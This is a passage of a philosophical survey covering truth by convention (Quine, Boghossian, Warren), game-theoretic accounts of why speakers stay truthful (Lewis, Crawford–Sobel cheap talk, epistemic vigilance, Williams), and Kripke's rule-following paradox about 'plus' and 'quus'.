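The problem is the step to line (d). Convention 2 is about all sentences and does not mention (a), (c) or (d). To apply it to them, someone has to reason as follows: if (a) and (c) are true, then (d) is true; (a) and (c) are true; so (d) is true.

This is good reasoning. But it goes from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", a pattern logicians call *modus ponens*, and convention 2 was supposed to make that pattern good. Suppose we use convention 2 to justify this step too. We then have to reason that if the two premises are true, then the conclusion is true; that the premises are true; and that the conclusion is therefore true. This is modus ponens again, and each time we use the convention, we have another such step to justify. Getting from "all sentences" to these particular sentences raises the same difficulty for a convention about the word "all".

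Quine acknowledged Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" in a footnote. Carroll's Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not yet that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept that if the first two claims are true, the third must be. The Tortoise adds this to his premises and still asks why he should accept the conclusion. Adding more premises will never help, because at some point a person has to draw the conclusion.

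Quine also put the difficulty in terms of meaning. The conventions use "if" and "every", which were supposed to have no meaning until the conventions gave them one, so nobody could have understood the conventions when they were announced.

All this counts only against conventions that people announce and then apply. Quine saw that people might follow conventions before stating them, just as they speak a language before anyone writes its grammar. He conceded that this account "accords well with what we actually do" and avoids the regress, but he doubted that calling such behaviour conventional would explain anything. When people agree that "Cambridge" on its own means the one in England, the convention visibly changes how they talk afterwards. But people who have always followed unstated conventions of logic behave just like people who firmly accept the truths of logic. Quine feared that "convention"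 would become "an idle label" if conventions did not have to be adopted deliberately.

Quine was also suspicious of the method because it works too widely. People could also declare true the axioms of geometry, "Nothing is later than itself", or a well-supported claim in physics, which they could give up if observations went against it. So logic is not set apart from other subjects by the fact that people could lay it down by convention. He thought logic differed in that people would give it up last, if at all.

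### What the meaning of a sentence leaves open

In Lewis's theory, a convention only selects a language and does not by itself determine whether a sentence of that language is true. Casimir Lewy used a similar distinction to argue against truth by convention in 1976, and Boghossian gave the best-known version of the argument. Boghossian started from the truism that a sentence is true if and only if, for some p, it means that p, and p.

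Convention can make the sentence "Either snow is white or it isn't" mean that either snow is white or it isn't. But the sentence is true only if, in addition, either snow is white or it isn't. Boghossian asked whether we should really suppose that this was not so until somebody gave the sentence a meaning. The convention changes what people say with certain words but does not change snow, just as calling a horse's tail a leg does not change the tail.

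When people seem to make a sentence true by declaring it true, they may only be choosing what a word means. Boghossian considered an example from the American philosopher Saul Kripke, in which someone introduces the word "metre" by stipulating that a certain stick is a metre long at a certain time. The stipulation helps make "The stick is a metre long" true, but only by choosing a length for "metre" to name. The stick already had that length and would have had it if nobody had thought of metres. In the same way, accepting every sentence of the form "Either p or not p" might pick out a meaning for "not" without making anything in the world so.

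Boghossian therefore kept implicit definition and rejected truth by convention. He thinks understanding words like "not" and "if" may still explain why people are justified in accepting the laws of logic. That would give the positivists much of the theory of knowledge they wanted, without their account of what makes logic true.

### Warren's unstated rules

Jared Warren's book *Shadows of Syntax* (2020) is the most detailed modern defence of the positivists' stronger claim. For Warren, the conventions of logic are rules of inference that speakers follow without first stating them. English speakers infer "It is cold and it is wet" from "It is cold" and "It is wet", and infer either of the shorter sentences from the longer one. A child can be disposed to do this without being able to describe it. Warren's conventions are more basic than Lewis's because they need not solve a coordination problem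 between people.

According to Warren, such rules give a logical word its entire meaning and are automatically *valid*, meaning they can never lead from truths to a falsehood in the speakers' own language. Nothing further has to be true of the world for them to be valid. Any sentence that speakers can prove by these rules without premises is therefore true, and the rules fully explain why.

Warren accepts a startling consequence of this, that even rules that let people infer any sentence from any other can be valid. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", which has two such rules. From any sentence A one may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" one may infer B. A villager could start from "Snow is white", infer "Snow is white tonk the well is dry", and conclude that the well is dry without looking. Most philosophers who think that rules give logical words their meanings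 have concluded that only some rules can do so. Warren thinks any rules can, as long as people are able to follow them. If people followed the rules for "tonk", the rules would be valid in their language and every sentence of it would be true. But the language would be useless, because "The well is dry" would no longer give any information about the well.

This theory has a good answer to Quine. His regress starts when someone has to derive a particular result from a general stated convention. A person who infers "The road floods" directly from "If it rains, the road floods" and "It is raining" isn't deriving anything from a stated convention, so the regress doesn't start. The infinite number of logical truths isn't a problem either, because one disposition can cover infinitely many sentences. Warren had already separated these two problems in *Revisiting Quine on Truth by Convention* and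 argued that both affect only stated conventions.

The "idle label" charge is harder to assess. Warren replies that following a rule of inference is more than finding certain sentences obvious. Someone who follows the basic rules for "and" can also get from "It is cold and it is wet" to "It is wet and it is cold" without a separate rule for changing the order, so those rules do explain something about what the person accepts. Topey (2019), in *Linguistic convention and worldly fact*, adds that Quine's worry would count against other theories of meaning as well.

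### Can people adopt a logic at all?

Several critics argue that unstated rules bring Quine's problem back. Zangwill, in *Against Logical Inferentialism*, holds that existing rules either have logical content or are followed for logical reasons, so following them already requires logic. Warren would deny both, since he describes rule-following in terms of dispositions. The larger question of whether dispositions are enough for following any rule, logical or not, belongs with the account of meaning as a matter of shared rules.

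Hattiangadi (2023), in *Logical Conventionalism and the Adoption Problem*, draws on an argument that Kripke developed in 1974. If someone never infers from a general claim to its instances, telling him that every general claim implies its instances won't help, because that is another general claim he won't apply. If he already makes such inferences, he doesn't need to be told. Hattiangadi argues that people cannot adopt general principles of logic even implicitly, so neither the meanings of logical words nor the validity of inferences can depend on people adopting such principles.

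Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, think that Kripke's problem rests on natural assumptions that one can resist, although they find a related difficulty for the most basic principles. Warren may also be able to avoid the problem, because he needs people to follow rules but does not need them to have begun by accepting a principle and then acting on it. The signalling models show how a pattern of behaviour can arise by trial and error among creatures that accept no principles, but they don't show that such a pattern amounts to following a rule of logic.

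*An Argument from Proof Theory against Implicit Conventionalism* (Golan 2024) raises a more technical objection. Logicians call a rule *derivable* if it can be built out of the basic rules, and *admissible* if it never leads from something provable to something unprovable. A rule can be admissible without being derivable. Suppose the only rules for "even" are that 0 is even, and that if a number is even, so is the number two greater. The reverse rule, which subtracts two, is admissible, but it can't be built out of the original rules because they never go from a number to a smaller one. Golan objects that nobody has said whether rules like this are valid by convention, and that any answer makes the theory less attractive. Warren replies that Golan's cases are really claims about what follows from what, and that general features of how people use their language can explain them.

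So Warren has answered Quine's regress argument as Quine stated it. The remaining dispute is about what it takes to follow a rule.

### Does explaining the sentence explain the fact?

Boghossian's argument has held up better. Warren's main reply is that what explains one claim need not explain an equivalent one. For example, the set whose only member is Socrates exists exactly when Socrates does, but the set exists because he does and not the other way around. Likewise, Warren says, conventions can explain why the sentence "Either snow is white or it isn't" is true without explaining why either snow is white or it isn't.

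Sider, in course notes titled *Warren's Conventionalism*, finds this surprising, because a conventionalist would surely want to explain why snow is white or it isn't. He also doubts that Warren's theory of meaning supports conventionalism. If a logical word always means whatever would make its users' rules valid, the rules would be valid in every language only because the meanings adjust to them, much as "metre" came to name whatever length the stick had. The facts described by sentences like "snow is white or it isn't" could still be independent of anyone's rules.

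Warren also questions whether there are any such facts. He denies that there are "logical facts" in the sense of pieces of reality that logic describes, but if a logical fact only reflects how people use words, he can allow that conventions explain it. He compares two ways of explaining why Harry Potter was invited to Hogwarts. We can say that J. K. Rowling wrote the story that way, or we can cite only events within the story. This makes his position consistent, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that snow's being white or not white is no more a story than snow's being white.

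The philosopher Hartry Field raised a related worry about the truth schema. As Warren reports it, Field doubts that we can go from "'p' is true by convention" to p, in which case truth by convention would not be truth. Warren answers that speakers reason the other way, first proving p by following their rules and then using the schema to conclude that "p" is true. In *Conventionalism about mathematics and logic*, Field (2022) also questions whether conventionalism about mathematics differs from two other views, one that treats mathematics as a useful fiction and one that holds that there is a vast range of mathematical universes for different theories to describe.

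Nyseth (2020), in *Linguistic Conventionalism and the Truth-Contrast Thesis*, seems to give the fairest verdict. He thinks Boghossian's point about the time before language is too quick, because a conventionalist can say that our present conventions make the sentence "Snow was white or not white before anyone spoke" true. But he has a better argument against conventionalism. "Germany or Argentina won the 2014 World Cup" is true because Germany won, even though it would also have been true if Argentina had. Likewise, "Snow is white or snow is not white" is true because snow is white. If snow had been some other colour, the sentence would have been true because snow was not white, so we don't need a special kind of truth by convention to explain why it is true.

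Topey goes further than most conventionalists in accepting that some facts about the world, such as that all vixens are foxes, hold by convention alone. Nyseth replies that the same reasoning would make it a matter of convention that snow is white, since that fact also helps make a logical truth true.

Nyseth does accept that conventions explain why these sentences could not have been false. The special theory of relativity guarantees that he is not moving faster than light, but the reason he isn't is that he travels on foot. Similarly, conventions can give a sentence a truth condition that is met however things turn out, but the facts still make the sentence true. No marriage could make "All bachelors are unmarried" false, because English speakers stop calling a man a bachelor once he marries. But each bachelor is unmarried because he hasn't married anyone, not because of the conventions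 of English.

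## What keeps speakers truthful when they want to persuade

People often speak to win someone over, and a false sentence may serve that purpose better than a true one. Suppose a horse dealer knows that a mare is lame. What "This mare is sound" means depends on the conventions of English, and whether it is true depends on the mare's condition, but neither gives the dealer any reason to admit that she is lame.

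Choosing a language creates no such temptation. Suppose two dealers meet at a fair, and each can do business in English or French. They understand each other only if they choose the same language. In each cell below, the first number is the first dealer's gain and the second is the other's.

| | Second dealer speaks English | Second dealer speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| First dealer speaks English | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
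| First dealer speaks French | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A dealer who expects the other dealer to speak English does best to speak English too, and he has no wish to trick him. Now suppose that they share a language and each sells the other a horse with a hidden fault. If both are honest, each gains 2. A dealer who lies about his own horse gains an extra 1 and reduces the buyer's gain by 2.

| | Second dealer is honest | Second dealer lies |
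|---|---|---|
| First dealer is honest | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First dealer lies | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each dealer gains 1 by lying, whatever the other does, so both lie and end up with 1, though both would rather have 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Amadae (2011) writes in *Normativity and Instrumentalism in David Lewis' Convention* that much of the early excitement about game theory concerned such conflicts, and that Lewis was unusual in applying it to cases where people's interests mostly coincide. In the table, a liar earns 3 if the other dealer is honest and only 1 if the other also lies, so even a liar wants everyone else to tell the truth.

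### Lewis's decent people

In "Languages and Language", Lewis considers an objection to his own theory. He holds that people keep to a convention because doing so serves their interests when others keep to it. But a decent person tells the truth even when he would gain by lying, because he has benefited from other people's truthfulness and owes them the same. That sounds like a social contract rather than a convention. Lewis replied that a person's interests include whatever he cares about, including his obligations. He agreed that truthfulness among decent people is a social contract, but he saw no reason why "it cannot be a social contract and a convention as well". *Short Writing Assignment 5* (2014), an exercise for philosophy students, cites this line and asks whether decent people have two quite different reasons to be truthful or one reason seen in two ways.

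Changing one assumption in the second table helps answer it. Suppose a decent dealer minds cheating an honest man as much as losing 2, but feels he owes a liar nothing. Lying to an honest partner now earns him 1 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 he gets by honesty. Two such dealers will be honest if each expects honesty, and will lie if each expects lies. Each has a reason to conform that depends on the other's conforming, as clause 3 of Lewis's definition requires, and neither wants to be the lone exception, as clause 4 requires. So the reply is consistent, and truthfulness among decent people can be both at once.

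Speakers still seem to have two reasons to be truthful in English. A dealer can fail to be truthful in English by being truthful in French, or by speaking English and lying. Convention explains why he speaks English, but only the obligation to repay other people's honesty explains why he doesn't lie. A dealer who enjoys that honesty without feeling obliged to repay it still faces the original payoff table. Lewis thought that selfish interests would keep even scoundrels truthful most of the time, but they could do so only if something outside the table made lying against a speaker's interests.

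Amadae objects more generally that Lewis reduces norms to satisfying preferences. People who act only on their preferences will break a norm whenever they gain by it. Lewis can answer that a preference for honesty may outweigh greed. He has less to say about Amadae's comparison with counting and alphabetising, which people can do correctly or incorrectly whether or not they benefit. The buyer of a lame horse thinks the dealer *ought* to have told him, and the dealer's lack of a preference for honesty is no defence.

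### How much a biased speaker can convey

Most speakers and hearers share some interests but not all. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what a hearer can learn from such a speaker when the choice of message has no direct effect on either one's payoff.

Suppose a horse's condition is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the dealer knows it. The buyer wants an accurate estimate. The dealer wants the buyer's estimate to be 0.1 too high, but no higher, because a badly disappointed buyer will return the horse. Each man's loss is the square of the difference between the buyer's estimate and the estimate that man wants.

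Exact figures won't work. If the buyer believed them, a dealer whose horse was at 0.5 would say 0.6. A buyer who knew this would subtract 0.1, so the dealer would say 0.7, and so on until the figures were useless.

But a coarser code is stable. Suppose the dealer says "poor" when the horse is below 0.3 and "good" when it is above. The buyer's best estimate is then the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "poor" and 0.65 for "good". If the horse is at 0.2, the dealer would like an estimate of 0.3. That is 0.15 away from the estimate for "poor" and 0.35 away from the estimate for "good", so he admits that the horse is poor. He would like to exaggerate a little, but saying "good" would exaggerate too much. At exactly 0.3 he wants an estimate of 0.4, which is 0.25 from each, and he doesn't mind which word he uses.

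The same calculation shows how fine a code can be. Where two neighbouring ranges meet, the estimate the dealer wants has to fall halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower range has length *L*, the upper has length *U* and the speaker's bias is *b*, then:

*U* − *L* = 4*b*

With a bias of 0.1, each range has to be 0.4 longer than the one below it. Two ranges fit, with lengths of 0.3 and 0.7. Three do not, because even if the lowest had no length, the other two would need lengths of 0.4 and 0.8, which total more than 1. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the upper range would have to be at least 1 longer than the lower, which leaves no room for a lower range, so nothing the dealer says is credible. With a bias of 0.01, a code can have seven ranges.

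Distrust hurts the dealer as well as the buyer:

| What the buyer learns | Buyer's average loss | Dealer's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The exact condition | 0 | 0.010 |
| "Poor" or "good" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.093 |

Before seeing the horse, the dealer would commit to giving exact figures if buyers would then believe him. Once he has seen it, he would rather exaggerate. Exact honesty is therefore a social contract between the dealer before he sees the horse and the dealer afterwards. Sobel and Crawford also found, under some further assumptions, that hearers do better when their preferences are closer to the speaker's.

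In the lantern game, the players' interests coincided, so the signals could match the states perfectly. At the horse fair, "good" has to cover an animal at 0.35, whatever the men would like the word to mean. So people can share meanings out of self-interest, but how precise those meanings can be depends on how far their interests overlap. Where the overlap is small, they need a penalty for lying or a way to check claims.

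### Penalties and proof

In this example, a small penalty for lying is enough to make the dealer give exact figures again. If the buyer believes him, the dealer can cut his own loss from 0.01 to zero by lying, so any penalty above 0.01 outweighs the gain. If only one lie in ten is discovered, the penalty has to be ten times as large. Ordinary sellers use both patter, which costs them nothing, and warranties, which are expensive if false. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) extends the model to speakers who can send both kinds of message.

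Reputation is a penalty that nobody has to enforce. Suppose the dealers in the prisoner's dilemma meet at fair after fair, and that once either catches the other lying, they both lie ever after. A lie then gains 1 today and, if it comes to light, costs 1 at every later fair. It doesn't pay if

*p* ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + *q*)

where *p* is the chance after each fair that there will be another and *q* is the chance that a lie comes to light. If every lie comes out, an even chance of meeting again keeps the dealers honest. If one in ten does, the chance of meeting again has to be about 91 percent. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, describe the same trade-off between a quick gain and a lasting reputation, and note that people who care less about the future may settle on a different policy from people who care more.

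Some claims can be proved on the spot. The dealer with the soundest horse at a fair will let buyers ride it. Buyers then think worse of any horse whose dealer refuses, so the dealer with the next best horse agrees too, and so on until buyers take any refusal as a sign of a bad horse. A hearer's partial knowledge is less dependable than proof. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, found that giving the hearer some imperfect evidence of his own could make the speaker's talk less informative.

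### Listeners on their guard

Penalties work only if somebody notices the lie. Sperber and colleagues argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which they call *epistemic vigilance*. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where people move without fear of collision while half-watching where everyone else is going. In the same way, people can trust one another in conversation because they are all a little on guard.

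The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had argued instead that people believe whatever they hear and reject it only afterwards. In one experiment, his participants read supposed facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted participants during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna was. In 2005, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements whose falsehood would matter more, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find automatic acceptance.

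Vigilance also starts early. By the age of two, children often contradict statements they think are false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest person will tell them something untrue.

But people are bad at telling from someone's manner whether he is lying. Even trained observers find it hard, including when the liars are three years old. People judge a stranger's trustworthiness after seeing a face for a tenth of a second, and their judgments correlate at 0.73 with those of people who look for as long as they like, but both groups may be wrong. So if vigilance keeps speakers honest, it probably does so less by detecting lies as they are told than by penalizing liars later. Vervet monkeys do a simple version of this when they stop responding to an individual that has given a series of false alarms.

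### Arguments as a way to check

A speaker whom nobody trusts can still persuade people by giving them reasons. The hearer accepts the conclusion because it follows from things he already believes, without relying on the speaker's honesty. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), propose that human reasoning evolved for this kind of persuasion, and that its main function is to produce arguments that convince others and to judge the arguments others produce.

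If they are right, people should reason better in a dispute than alone. The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other show, for example, A, K, 4 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About 10 percent of people get it right alone, but the figure reached 80 percent in groups that discussed it.

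Groups succeed partly because once one member sees the answer, he can usually convince the rest. But a group of five people who each have a one-in-ten chance of solving the puzzle will contain a solver only about 41 percent of the time. So discussion must also have produced the answer in many groups where nobody started with it, and Mercier and Sperber cite other studies in which this happened. Paying people to get the answer right makes little difference. Transcripts show that most people changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them, so they weren't just deferring to a clever colleague. They also treated a rival answer as a mistake to argue against, a habit that the philosopher Huw Price explains by a norm of truth.

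Hearers can also judge persuasive arguments, at least when the subject matters to them. Mercier and Sperber report that Petty and Cacioppo gave students arguments for a compulsory final-year examination. Some heard a strong argument, that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed such an examination. Others heard a weak one, from a graduate student who said that since he had to take such examinations, undergraduates should too. Students who would have to sit the examination found the strong argument much more persuasive.

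The theory also predicts that people will look mainly for support for their own side, and they do. They rarely think of objections to their own views, yet nearly all the mock jurors in one study could find objections to a verdict that was not theirs. This one-sidedness does little harm when people who disagree argue with each other, but when a group already agrees, nobody tests the arguments and the members become more confident.

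Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but holds that people then came to use it to reflect and to weigh decisions. This dispute hardly matters here, because arguments help hearers check what they are told whichever use came first. A more serious limit is that the card puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. If a dealer argues that a mare is sound because a vet passed her yesterday, the buyer can check the inference but still has to trust him about the vet. Some audiences also don't want to check. Mercier and Sperber (2019) accept that people sometimes give reasons mainly to show which group they belong to, though they doubt that this use shaped the evolution of reasoning.

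### Valuing truthfulness for its own sake

Selfish speakers are least reliable when they are unlikely to be caught lying. The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people could be relied on in such cases only if they cared about truthfulness itself. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he imagined a small society in a "state of nature", with a language but few other institutions. Its members need to pool what they know, because someone up a tree can see things that those on the ground can't. To do this, they need two dispositions, which Williams called *accuracy* (taking trouble to get one's beliefs right) and *sincerity* (saying what one believes).

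Accuracy and sincerity are both useful to the group, but the man up the tree may have spotted game that he would like to keep for himself. If he values sincerity only for what it brings him, he will lie whenever lying brings him more. The others can work this out, so they can't rely on him when they most need to. Williams concluded that accuracy and sincerity can serve their purpose only if people value them for their own sake. People must also be able to make sense of valuing them by connecting them with other things they care about, such as honour or friendship, and societies do this in different ways.

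Williams called this story a genealogy. It explains a value by the need the value serves, and is not meant to describe an actual prehistory. Someone who learns the explanation can still value sincerity, much as people still love their friends after learning that friendship is useful.

The argument seems too strong for a village where people meet every day and most lies are discovered, since by the calculation above even purely selfish neighbours could stay honest there. It applies better to secrets and to dealings with strangers. It also doesn't explain how people come to value sincerity for its own sake. Nobody can acquire that value just by noticing that it would be useful for people to have it, so parents and neighbours have to pass it on through praise and blame. That would give Lewis's decent dealer the obligation that Lewis's theory took for granted.

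### Talk that isn't an exchange of information

All these accounts treat talk mainly as a way for people to get information from one another. In *Non-Ideal Foundations of Language*, Keiser (2023) thinks that Lewis's theory went wrong by starting with cooperative speakers exchanging information and expecting to fit everything else in later. Keiser objects that people also use language to joke or manipulate, and that a theory of what makes a language the one they speak has to cover such uses from the start.

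Keiser describes communities that Lewis's definition seems to exclude. People might speak ironically most of the time and still speak English. Lewis said that their real language would be a systematic variant of English, in which a sentence they always use ironically has the opposite meaning. Keiser replies that some nonliteral speech, such as metaphor, is too unsystematic to be treated this way. In another example, students of Latin can read old texts and compose new sentences, although they hardly ever use Latin to tell one another anything. Lewis could restrict his convention to serious conversations in which the hearer wants to know something and the speaker wants to tell him, but Keiser finds this restriction arbitrary.

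Keiser's other evidence comes from changes in pronunciation. People on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, had come to sound more like mainlanders, but in the 1960s the linguist William Labov found that young islanders in fishing and farming were beginning to sound like their grandparents again. Tourism from the mainland was threatening their livelihoods, and the old vowels marked them as islanders. These young people did not want everyone to talk as they did. Lewis himself had described a similar case, in which nasty people dress like the majority but want a few others to dress differently so that they have someone to sneer at. He denied that this was a convention, because clause 4 requires people to want everyone to conform.

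The island example is evidence against clause 4, but much weaker evidence against truthfulness. An islander who says "The boat has sunk" in his grandfather's accent still misleads his hearers if the boat is afloat. Latin is also a weaker example than it seems, because its students learn what the words mean from a tradition that goes back to people who used Latin to tell one another things.

Keiser proposes that the conventions of a language are conventions for *directing attention*. By uttering "The mare is sound", a dealer gets the buyer to think about the mare's being sound. Both need the sentence to do that, even if the dealer is lying and the buyer suspects it. The same convention serves for jokes and stories, and speakers and hearers can share it even if they have few other interests in common. This account handles persuasion better than Lewis's because it separates understanding a sentence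 from believing it. But "Suppose the mare is sound" directs the buyer's attention to the same thing, and only the assertion gives him a grievance if the mare turns out to be lame. Keiser leaves this difference to a further theory of what speakers do beyond directing attention.

### Can a language do without the norm?

Sperber and colleagues argue, against many philosophers, that people can understand one another without taking most of what they hear to be true. In their example, Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner party. Andy, who thinks Joan is an underpaid junior academic, objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara answers, "Joan has money." The interpretation that best fits Andy's own beliefs is that Joan has at least some money. But he takes Barbara to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, which he may not believe, because he looks for a meaning that would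 be worth telling him if it were true.

But Andy already knows what the words mean. A child could not learn the word "cow" if she heard it just as often when there were no cows around, and no talk or pictures of them. A language therefore needs enough truthful use to keep its sentences connected with the facts, but this is a weaker requirement than a norm of truthfulness. The dealer who calls a horse at 0.2 "poor" is only pursuing his own interests, yet the buyer still learns something from what he says.

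The norm mainly lets people get information from more speakers and in more detail. They can ask a stranger for an exact figure they can't check, and blame him if he makes it up. Without the norm, they would first have to work out the stranger's interests, and would often have to settle for a vague answer like "poor" or "good".

The norm still does not cover everything people hold speakers to. Pufendorf's villager, who misremembered the road, would fall short of Williams's standard of accuracy because he did not take enough trouble. But if he had walked the road that morning and a bridge had collapsed since, the traveller would still correct him, even though he had been as sincere and careful as anyone could ask.

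## Meaning as a matter of shared rules

One way to explain the traveller's complaint is that the villager broke a rule for the words he used. On this view, anyone who uses "open" to mean what other English speakers mean by it is bound by a rule about which roads to call open. If the bridge is down, the villager has broken that rule, even though he did his honest best.

This claim is stronger than Lewis's. His conventions are regularities that people maintain because it suits them, and a convention need not include any instruction to conform. A rule also covers cases that haven't come up yet. The rule for "plus" gives one answer for every pair of numbers, including numbers nobody has ever written down. It is hard to say what makes a speaker a follower of that rule rather than another that has given the same answers so far.

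### 68 + 57

Saul Kripke pressed this difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which sets out an argument that he found in Wittgenstein's later work but did not endorse. According to Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, the book has prompted nearly as much writing as Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, which it discusses.

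Suppose that Jones has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but suggests that Jones has never used "plus" for addition. She has used it for *quaddition*, which Kripke defined like this:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

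*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

All her past answers fit both functions. So if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, perhaps she should say 5.

Kripke thought this suggestion was wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic lets her appeal to any fact about her behaviour or her mind, and grants that her memory is perfect. The problem is therefore whether there was any fact about what she meant, not how she could know it. If there was no such fact yesterday, there is also none about what she means today.

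Lewis's reply to the "cabbage" grammar, that people extend their usage by straight rules, not bent ones, doesn't help here, because the sceptic wants to know what about Jones makes her rule the straight one.

### What could settle it

A good answer has to distinguish addition from all its rivals and show that Jones *should* say 125, not just that she feels like saying it. Kripke's sceptic considers about ten candidates, eight of which fail fairly quickly.

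| What might make "plus" mean addition | The sceptic's reply |
|---|---|
| Jones's past answers | They fit quaddition just as well. |
| An instruction she learned, such as "Count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count them all" | By "count" she may have meant *quount*, which gives 5 if either heap had 57 marbles or more. |
| Laws of arithmetic that she accepts | She has used the signs in those laws for only a few numbers, so they have bent readings too. |
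| An image in her mind | An image doesn't settle how to apply it. A green patch could stand for "green", or for "green until 2100 and blue afterwards". |
| A special feeling of meaning addition | A feeling doesn't tell her what to say about 68 and 57. |
| A calculator that does what she intends | It has limits and can break down, and only somebody's intentions settle which of its answers are faults. |
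| An abstract meaning, of the kind Frege believed in, that belongs to the word | That meaning may pick out addition, but something has to make it the one she grasps. |
| The simplicity of addition | Simplicity can help us choose between two accounts of a fact, but the sceptic is asking what the fact is. |

Like several of the other replies, the instruction about marbles gives Jones one more thing to interpret, and a sceptic who can reinterpret "plus" can also reinterpret "count". If Jones needs a second rule to interpret the first, she will need a third to interpret the second, and so on. Robert Brandom later used this regress in a theory of assertion.

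Jones's *dispositions*, or what she would do in various circumstances, are harder to dismiss. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would shatter if someone hit it with a rock. Likewise, even before anyone asked Jones for 68 + 57, she would have said 125 if asked, which rules out quaddition as Kripke first defined it.

The sceptic then moves the cut-off to numbers so long that Jones would die before she got to the end of them. She has no disposition to add such numbers, so a function that matches addition for every pair she could manage, and gives 5 for the rest, fits her dispositions as well as addition does. Asking what she would say if she had a much larger brain doesn't help, because, as Kripke replied, we have no idea, and she might go insane. If we add that she would still carry out her original intentions, we are assuming that she intended to add, which is what we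 were trying to show.

Mistakes are another problem for the view that a speaker's dispositions determine what he means. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. On this view, he must mean some function for which 28 is the right answer. Most people would say instead that he means addition and is bad at it. Kripke thought that nearly all the objections to the view came down to the fact that dispositions determine what someone *will* say, not what they *should* say.

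Simon Blackburn defended dispositions by pointing out that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri too, even though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, Jones might have a disposition to add enormous numbers that she won't live long enough to show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives Boghossian's reply. The glass could reach Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this hardly shows that she has the potential to become world champion.

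Warren's defence of truth by convention depends on dispositions being enough for following a rule. He treats the disposition to add as a composite of simpler ones. Jones adds long numbers by adding pairs of digits and carrying, and she has a disposition for each of those steps. This seems a better answer to the problem of large numbers than Blackburn's. But Jones sometimes slips even on small steps, so Warren counts only what she does in normal situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2026) objects that he cannot say which situations are normal without presupposing that she means addition. Unless he can, his account of logic lacks a foundation. The same notes report that Andrea Guardo defended dispositions in 2025 by giving up the demand for standards of correctness and revising the notion of meaning. His defence keeps Jones's habit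 of saying 125, but it does not show that 125 is the correct answer, which is what the sceptic asked her to justify.

The last candidate is that meaning addition is a basic state that can't be explained in other terms. Kripke allowed that this might be irrefutable but called it desperate, because it leaves unexplained how a finite mind could be in a state that covers infinitely many sums. Crispin Wright answered that ordinary intentions also cover unlimited cases. If a landowner intends to prosecute any trespasser, his intention applies to endless possible trespassers, though he hasn't thought about each of them. Wright accepted that philosophers still have to explain how people know their own intentions so directly.

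Miller (2024), in *Wittgenstein and the possibility of meaning*, develops a view of this kind, on which understanding a word is intending to exercise one's ability to use it in accordance with its meaning. The view faces a regress that Boghossian described. Boghossian (2025), reviewing the book, explains that on the intuitive picture, a person who follows a rule has accepted it. But rules are general, so it seems that Jones must infer what her rule for addition requires for 68 and 57. Inferring is itself a case of following a rule, so she would need a further inference to do that, as in Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. Miller had suggested in 2015 that accepting a rule can cause someone to apply it, in the right kind of way, without an inference. That would stop the regress but leave the intention itself unexplained, as one would expect from a theory that treats such states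 as basic.

### The sceptical solution

If all the candidates fail, no fact about Jones makes it true that she means addition. If "Jones means addition" can be true only if such a fact exists, and the same goes for every word and speaker, then nobody ever means anything. Kripke called this conclusion "insane and intolerable". It would also make the sceptic's own words meaningless.

The solution that Kripke found in Wittgenstein is *sceptical* because it accepts that no fact makes "Jones means addition" true. It instead describes when people may say that Jones means addition and how saying so is useful to them. It explains talk about meaning by *warranted assertibility*, the status of a claim that a speaker or a community has good enough grounds to make.

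Smith, who has now learned to carry, may say Jones means addition if her answers agree with his in enough cases, especially the simple ones. Her mistakes must also look like slips in a method he recognises. If she answers 115 because she forgot to carry, he will think she means addition but made a mistake. If she answers 5, he will try to correct her, and if she keeps giving such answers, he will stop saying she means addition. According to Hossein Khani's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, someone who deviates often enough and cannot be corrected no longer takes part in the community's life and communication. These judgments are useful because people need to know whom they can deal with. For example, a customer who asks for five red apples needs a grocer who uses "five" as she does.

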